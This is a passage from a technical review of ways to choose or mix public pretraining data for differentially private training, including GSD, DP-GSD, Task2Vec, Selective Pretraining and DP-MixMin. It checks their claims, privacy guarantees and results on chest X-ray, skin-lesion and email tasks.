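Bad public data also did much less harm than with GEP. The worst case was classifying skin lesions with DenseNet121 after a second phase on chest X-rays, which scored half a point lower than using no public data. Good public data could help a lot. Only 300 public images from HAM10000 raised the AUC by 1.7 points on DenseNet121 and by 11.3 on ViT, though the test-set problem may have inflated these figures.

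Even so, the choice of network often mattered more than the choice of public data. On HAM10000, DenseNet121 without a second phase beat ViT's best result, but on ChestX-ray14, ViT without a second phase beat every result from the other two networks. GSD doesn't help choose a network. On ChestX-ray14, ViT had larger distances than DenseNet121 for all three public datasets, but better AUCs.

### Whether to use any public data

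GSD can rank the candidates, but it doesn't show whether the best of them will improve the model, because no cutoff would separate helpful datasets from harmful ones. On ViT, CIFAR-100 raised the AUC by 3.4 points for HAM10000, at a distance of 0.97, but lowered it by 0.1 for ChestX-ray14, at 0.98. With GEP, MNIST at a distance of 0.50 added 4 points of accuracy on Fashion MNIST, while CIFAR-100 at 0.55 ruined the chest X-ray model.

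This is to be expected, because the benefit of public data depends partly on how well the model does without it, which the distance doesn't measure. On HAM10000, ViT did so badly without a second phase that even children's chest X-rays improved it by 5 points. They may have helped just by giving the new parameters a better starting point than random values.

Gu and colleagues write that it may be "prudent" to compute GSD before using a public dataset, citing the harm from CIFAR-100. In that experiment, a trainer using GSD would have chosen a better candidate if there was one. If CIFAR-100 had been the only candidate, a distance of 0.55 would not have been a clear warning. The trainer would have had to compare private training with and without it, and each extra run on the private data leaks more information.

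### Measuring with a small probe network

A trainer who hasn't settled on a network would have to measure GSD separately for each option. Storing a separate gradient for every example also takes a lot of memory when the network is large. Gu and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by computing the distances on a "probe network" with two convolutional layers, one linear layer and about 30,000 parameters. The trainer would measure once on the probe and use the ranking for any larger model.

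For ChestX-ray14, the probe gave distances of 0.39 to the dataset's own images, 0.52 to KagChest and 0.58 to CIFAR-100, the same order as on all three large networks. For HAM10000, it gave 0.42 to the dataset's own images, 0.55 to KagSkin, 0.67 to CIFAR-100 and 0.76 to KagChest. The order of the last two was wrong for ViT, where KagChest was closer than CIFAR-100 and gave an AUC 1.6 points higher. Their order hardly matters for DenseNet121 and ResNet152, where the two distances were equal to two decimal places and the AUCs differed by less than 0.1 points.

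In their list of contributions, Gu and colleagues write that the ordering "remains fixed across architectures", but their table contradicts this. The probe did identify the best and second-best public datasets for both medical tasks. These were easy to guess, since the best was always the private dataset's own images and the second-best showed the same part of the body. The 2023 version has no probe results for the standard benchmarks, where the right choices were less obvious.

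### Comparison with Task2Vec

Gu and colleagues considered only one existing method similar to theirs, which Alessandro Achille and colleagues presented in *Task2Vec* (2019). Task2Vec turns a dataset into a vector using the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions on that dataset are to changes in its weights. Related tasks should get nearby vectors. Achille's team used these vectors to choose a pre-trained network for a new task without fine-tuning every option, and the networks they chose performed close to the best one available.

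On ChestX-ray14, Task2Vec correctly ranked the dataset's own images closest, at a distance of 0.052. But it gave KagChest and CIFAR-100 the same distance, 0.16, although their AUCs differed by 18 points in the 2023 experiments with GEP. On HAM10000, it ranked chest X-rays as more similar to the skin lesions than KagSkin's pictures of moles were, but KagSkin was the better public dataset on all three networks, by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

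Gu and colleagues conclude that GSD "compares favorably to other measures of dataset distance". They tested one other measure, Task2Vec, on two private datasets, and Task2Vec was designed for choosing networks. The evidence is enough to prefer GSD to Task2Vec for this purpose. A harder comparison would have been with a person picking the most similar images by eye, who would have avoided both of Task2Vec's mistakes.

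### From "monotone" to "well-correlated"

Gu, Kamath and Wu wrote in the abstract of the 2023 version that accuracy is "monotone" in the distance, meaning that a closer public dataset never gives a worse model. In the 2025 revision, they replaced "monotone" with "well-correlated", which allows for exceptions.

In the 2023 results, GSD got all ten rankings right, apart from two ties, when the distance and the accuracy came from the same network. Four of these rankings used GEP and six used second-phase pre-training. Guessing would almost never do this well. But in most of these rankings, a person looking at the images would have done equally well by putting the private dataset's own images first, similar ones second and unrelated ones last.

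GSD's rankings clearly contradicted common sense in about three cases, all with GEP. As public data, CIFAR-100 ranked above CIFAR-10's own images for CIFAR-10, flowers ranked above handwritten digits for Fashion MNIST, and everyday photographs ranked above digits on colored backgrounds for house numbers. The higher-ranked dataset gave the better result each time, by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 points.

Gaps this small may not be reliable, because the 2023 tables give one number per experiment and no measure of variation between runs. Three chest X-ray results in the 2025 revision have direct counterparts in the 2023 version, and they changed by 0.09, 0.14 and 0.20 points, which gives a rough idea of that variation. Single runs probably vary more, since an average of three is steadier than one run. By this standard, the CIFAR-100 result is probably real, but the house-number result could be chance. The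 whole DenseNet121 ranking on ChestX-ray14 could also be chance, because only a quarter of a point separates the best public dataset from the worst, and the result with no public data falls between them.

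## Keeping the choice private, and later methods

Gu and colleagues computed all of these distances from private gradients without clipping or noise, so the guarantee of ε = 2 does not cover the choice of public dataset. In their experiments this did not expose anyone in the training set, because the private batch came from test images. A hospital would also need to protect the patients in its batch, even if they were not in the training set.

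The selection step outputs only the name of a public dataset, but it is not differentially private. Suppose two public datasets are almost equally close to the private batch, and one patient's unusual scan has a large gradient along a direction that only the second dataset shares. The trainer picks the second dataset if this patient is in the batch and the first if they are not. The probability of picking the second is therefore 1 in one case and 0 in the other, which the definition of differential privacy rules out for any finite ε and any δ below 1. An attacker who knows every other record in the batch could work out from the choice whether the patient was there.

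Such near-ties are probably rare. The three public datasets for chest X-rays had clearly different distances in 2023, and one scan among 2,000 is unlikely to change their order. A choice between three datasets also reveals at most 1.6 bits of information, which is less than publishing the distances would reveal.

### Treating the choice as a hyperparameter

Gu, Kamath and Wu defend the unprotected calculation by comparing it to the selection of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and the clipping threshold that researchers usually choose by trying several values on the private data. They expect the leakage from GSD to be "comparable to the cost of non-private hyperparameter selection", which researchers usually disregard. They add that GSD needs only one batch of private examples, and that the distance is interesting to study in its own right.

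This describes common practice accurately, but the two papers they cite for it give reasons to change it. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, by Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke (2022), shows that choosing hyperparameters from non-private runs can leak private information. It also proves that the leakage can be modest if every candidate run is differentially private. In one version of the procedure, the trainer draws the number of runs at random, trains that many private models and releases only the best. The privacy loss then grows roughly with the logarithm of the expected number of runs. Plain GSD doesn't meet that privacy condition, because none of its steps are differentially private.

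In *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2022), Shubhankar Mohapatra and colleagues, including Kamath, call tuning "honest" if the privacy loss it causes counts towards the total privacy budget, and they recommend optimizers that need less tuning. The selection in the GSD experiments did not meet this standard.

Others have since tried to reduce or avoid the privacy loss from tuning hyperparameters. *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) combines several hyperparameters into one number and tunes it privately. *Towards Hyperparameter-Free Optimization with Differential Privacy* adjusts the learning rate automatically instead of using grid search, on the grounds that grid search raises the risk of leakage because its selection depends on the data.

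With only three candidate public datasets, a trainer could also skip GSD, train privately with each one and use Papernot and Steinke's accounting to release the best model. This compares actual accuracy instead of a proxy for it, but it requires several full training runs, which GSD was meant to avoid.

### DP-GSD

Gu and colleagues also propose a private version, DP-GSD. The trainer clips each private gradient to length c and finds the top-k subspace with a differentially private form of principal component analysis. The remaining steps are the same as in GSD and don't use the private data again, so they cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. A trainer can therefore compare one private subspace with a hundred public datasets with no more privacy loss than comparing it with one, as long as the network and k stay fixed. Private hyperparameter search lacks this advantage because each extra candidate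 requires using the private data again.

Several algorithms can find the private subspace. Gu and colleagues analyze one by Chaudhuri, Sarwate and Sinha, which draws the subspace at random but strongly favors good ones. If the rows of G are the m clipped gradients and A = GᵀG/m, the probability density of a subspace with perpendicular unit directions V is proportional to

exp( (mε / 2c²) · tr(VᵀAV) )

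The trace is the average squared length of the gradients after projection into the subspace. Subspaces with a larger trace are exponentially more likely to be drawn, and a larger ε strengthens this effect. Sampling from this distribution is hard in high dimensions. The usual method is a simulation that approaches the distribution step by step, and the privacy guarantee holds only once the simulation has converged.

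Theorem 2 in the March 2023 paper puts the privacy level of DP-GSD at ε/c², which can only be right when c = 1. Raising the clipping threshold c gives each record more influence and should weaken the guarantee, but ε/c² shrinks as c grows, which would mean a stronger guarantee. The proof shows that one record can change the score by at most c². The guarantee is therefore ε for the density above, which the proof uses, and εc² for the pseudocode, which omits the division by c².

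### How many private examples DP-GSD needs

Theorem 3 gives a batch size at which DP-GSD's distance is within ρ of the non-private one with probability at least 1 − η:

m > pc² / (εα(1 − √(1 − ρ²))) · ( 4 log(1/η)/p + 2 log(8λ₁/(ρ²α)) )

Here λ₁ is the gradients' average squared length along their top direction, and α is λ₁ minus the same quantity for the second direction. The theorem covers only k = 1, but the experiments used k = 16.

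The small probe network has p = 30,000. Suppose that c = 1, ε = 2 and ρ = 0.1, and that half of the squared length lies along the top direction and a quarter along the second, so λ₁ = 0.5 and α = 0.25. These values are generous, since clipping at c = 1 limits the total squared length across all directions to 1. The first factor is then about 12 million and the second about 14.8 (the η term is negligible), so about 180 million private examples are enough. Gu and colleagues used 300, or 2,000 for the chest X-rays, and all of ChestX-ray14 has about 100,000.

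This is a sufficient number, and DP-GSD might manage with far fewer. How many fewer can be estimated from the density. Let t be the squared cosine between the sampled direction and the true top direction. The preference for good directions grows like exp(mελ₁t/2), but the share of directions that are this good shrinks like (1 − t)^(p/2), because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The two effects balance at

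t ≈ 1 − p/(mελ₁)

which is 1 − 30,000/m in this example. For t = 0.99, where the error in the distance is at most 0.1, m must be about 3 million. With 30,000 examples or fewer the formula has no positive solution, and the sampled direction is close to random. A private batch of 2,000 would therefore tell the trainer almost nothing.

Ranking the public datasets should take less data than measuring their distances. The error in the sampled direction is nearly perpendicular to every public direction, so it reduces every candidate's apparent similarity to the private data by about the same factor. At m = 60,000 the measured squared cosine is half its true value, which could be enough to rank clearly different datasets correctly. ChestX-ray14 has 78,466 training images, so this is feasible if the trainer uses most of them. Using ε = 2 for the choice and another 2 for training on the same images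 would bring the total to 4.

The other 15 directions are a bigger obstacle. By the same reasoning, a direction with a hundredth of the squared length needs about 1.5 million examples before it becomes detectable. Better algorithms may help, but *Optimal Rates for Adaptive Private k PCA* gives O(√(dk/n) + dk/(εn)) as the best possible error for randomly drawn data, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. The second term is the error added by privacy, and it grows with the number of parameters. This growth may not apply to data that lie very close to a low-dimensional subspace, which plausibly includes gradients with a few very large singular values.

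Gu and colleagues did not test DP-GSD in the March 2023 paper. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 revision in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* and report that its private selection step was "never empirically validated".

### Choosing examples within one corpus

A trainer can keep the choice of public data private without estimating a gradient subspace. In *Selective Pretraining for Private Finetuning* (2024), Da Yu, who led the work on GEP, and colleagues trained a classifier with differential privacy to recognize text from the private domain. They then ran it over a large public corpus and pre-trained only on the examples it ranked highest. Scoring more public text with the trained classifier uses no more of the privacy budget.

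This method selects text from a corpus the trainer has already chosen, so its scope is narrower than GSD's. Chen and colleagues report that it beat unfiltered pre-training for smaller models but only matched it for GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), while using 15% of a Web text collection instead of all of it.

### DP-MixMin: learning a mixture

Chen and colleagues, who include Papernot, drop the idea of picking one public dataset. Their method, DP-MixMin, learns how much weight to give each of several datasets in pre-training:

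1. Train a small "proxy" model on each public dataset. The proxies never see private data.
2. Set aside part of the private data, and run every proxy on it.
3. Starting from equal weights, adjust the weights so that the weighted average of the proxies' predictions fits the private labels better. At each step, clip every example's gradient and add noise, as in DP-SGD.
4. Pre-train the final model on the public datasets in the proportions that result.
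5. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Averaging predictions can replace training on a mixture because of an earlier non-private result called MixMin. If the datasets have the same kinds of inputs and differ only in their labels, the best possible model for a mixture gives the weighted average of the predictions from each dataset's best model. The trainer can then find the weights by solving a convex problem, without training a new model for every mixture.

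Privacy is much easier to protect here than in DP-GSD because the method learns so few numbers, only 14 for 14 public datasets. Steps 3 and 5 also use different private records, so the overall ε is the larger of the two values instead of their sum. However, splitting the records leaves fewer for fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues prove that private random search can do much worse as the number of datasets K grows. Good mixtures become exponentially rare among random ones, so the search has to try exponentially many. The ε it needs for a fixed error therefore grows at least in proportion to K, while for the convex problem an ε that grows in proportion to √K is enough. This result applies only to mixtures, because a trainer choosing a single dataset has only K options to try.

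The main test used ChestX-ray14, the same X-rays as in the GSD experiments. Chen and colleagues treated each of its 14 diseases as a separate private task. The "public datasets" were the 14 labels of another X-ray collection, either CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, so all 14 candidates had the same images. They gave 10% of the private training data to learning the weights. These are the gains in average AUC over pre-training with equal weights:

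| Public collection | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 3.7 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| MIMIC-CXR | 3.3 points | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

Making the choice private reduced accuracy only slightly. At ε = 1, the average AUC with CheXpert was 71.1%, compared with 71.2% when Chen and colleagues learned the weights without noise and used all the private training data for both steps. With MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 71.7% and 72.3%. The quality of the proxies also had little effect. For one lung condition, training the CheXpert proxy for one to six passes gave AUCs between 74.2% and 74.9%, compared with 70.7% for equal weights.

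The other baselines were no public pre-training and the best of a random sample of mixtures. Chen and colleagues did not compare DP-MixMin with pre-training on the single most relevant label, which a person could often pick by name. For an enlarged heart, DP-MixMin's gain over no pre-training was about five times that of equal weights, but some of the benefit may come from finding the CheXpert label for an enlarged heart.

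Experiments on text gave similar results. The private data was about 80,000 emails from 148 Enron employees, and the privacy guarantee covered all of a person's emails together. The public data was 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. At ε = 1, DP-MixMin used 30% of the private data to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 19.88 with equal weights to 16.78. With 10% of the private data, perplexity averaged 17.97, but it varied so much over three runs (a standard deviation of 2.72) that the improvement is uncertain.

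Even in this pipeline, ε does not account for every choice made using private data. Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on one of the private X-ray tasks and picked the pre-training stage that scored best on private validation images. Gu and colleagues also relied on leaving such choices out of ε in 2023, and the practice is evidently still common.

### What the leakage audit measured

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the learned weights leak private information in practice. They ran the weight-learning step 2,000 times per test, with and without a target example, and measured how well an attacker who knew all the other private records could tell the two cases apart. The attacker's success gives a lower bound on the real ε.

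With noise set for ε = 1, the bound was 0 for a real patient's scan and at most 0.131 for an artificial example designed to have as much influence as clipping allows. Without noise it reached 5.60, or a factor of about 270 between the two probabilities. That is roughly the highest bound possible from 2,000 runs at 95% confidence, so the attacker may have been right every time, and the true leakage could be larger.

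This is good evidence against assuming that choosing public data is harmless because the choice is only a hyperparameter. Nobody appears to have run the same audit on GSD, though. DP-MixMin releases 14 exact weights, and a tiny shift in them can expose a record, while GSD releases only the name of one dataset, which most records cannot change. But plain GSD does no clipping, so nothing limits the influence of a single extreme record.

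### Sources that share the same images

The X-ray experiment also shows a case where GSD cannot work. GSD replaces all labels with random ones, so 14 candidates with identical images should all get the same distance to the private task, apart from chance. Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that GSD "breaks down by construction" here.

Using the true labels would hardly help. In a yes-or-no task, changing an example's label reverses its gradient, and in an untrained network whose predictions are near 50%, the gradient's length stays almost the same. The subspace depends only on the line each gradient lies on and the gradient's length, so it would barely change. To benefit from the labels, GSD would need a different way of comparing datasets or a network that has already learned something about the task.

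The argument doesn't apply to the public datasets used to test GSD, which contain different kinds of images, such as moles, children's X-rays and everyday photographs. Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that they implemented GSD and got no meaningful results, but the appendix they cite gives the argument but no GSD scores. They add that GSD could at most choose between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as whole collections, and that DP-MixMin on either collection beats equal weights on the better one. That is a fair point for this task, where the labels matter more than the images.

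DP-MixMin has the opposite limitation. Its objective assumes that the public image datasets all have the same input distribution, and its proxies must make predictions that can be averaged and compared with the private labels. A proxy trained on the 100 everyday classes of CIFAR-100 cannot classify a skin lesion. Chen and colleagues point to a more general objective for sources with different inputs, but they did not test it.
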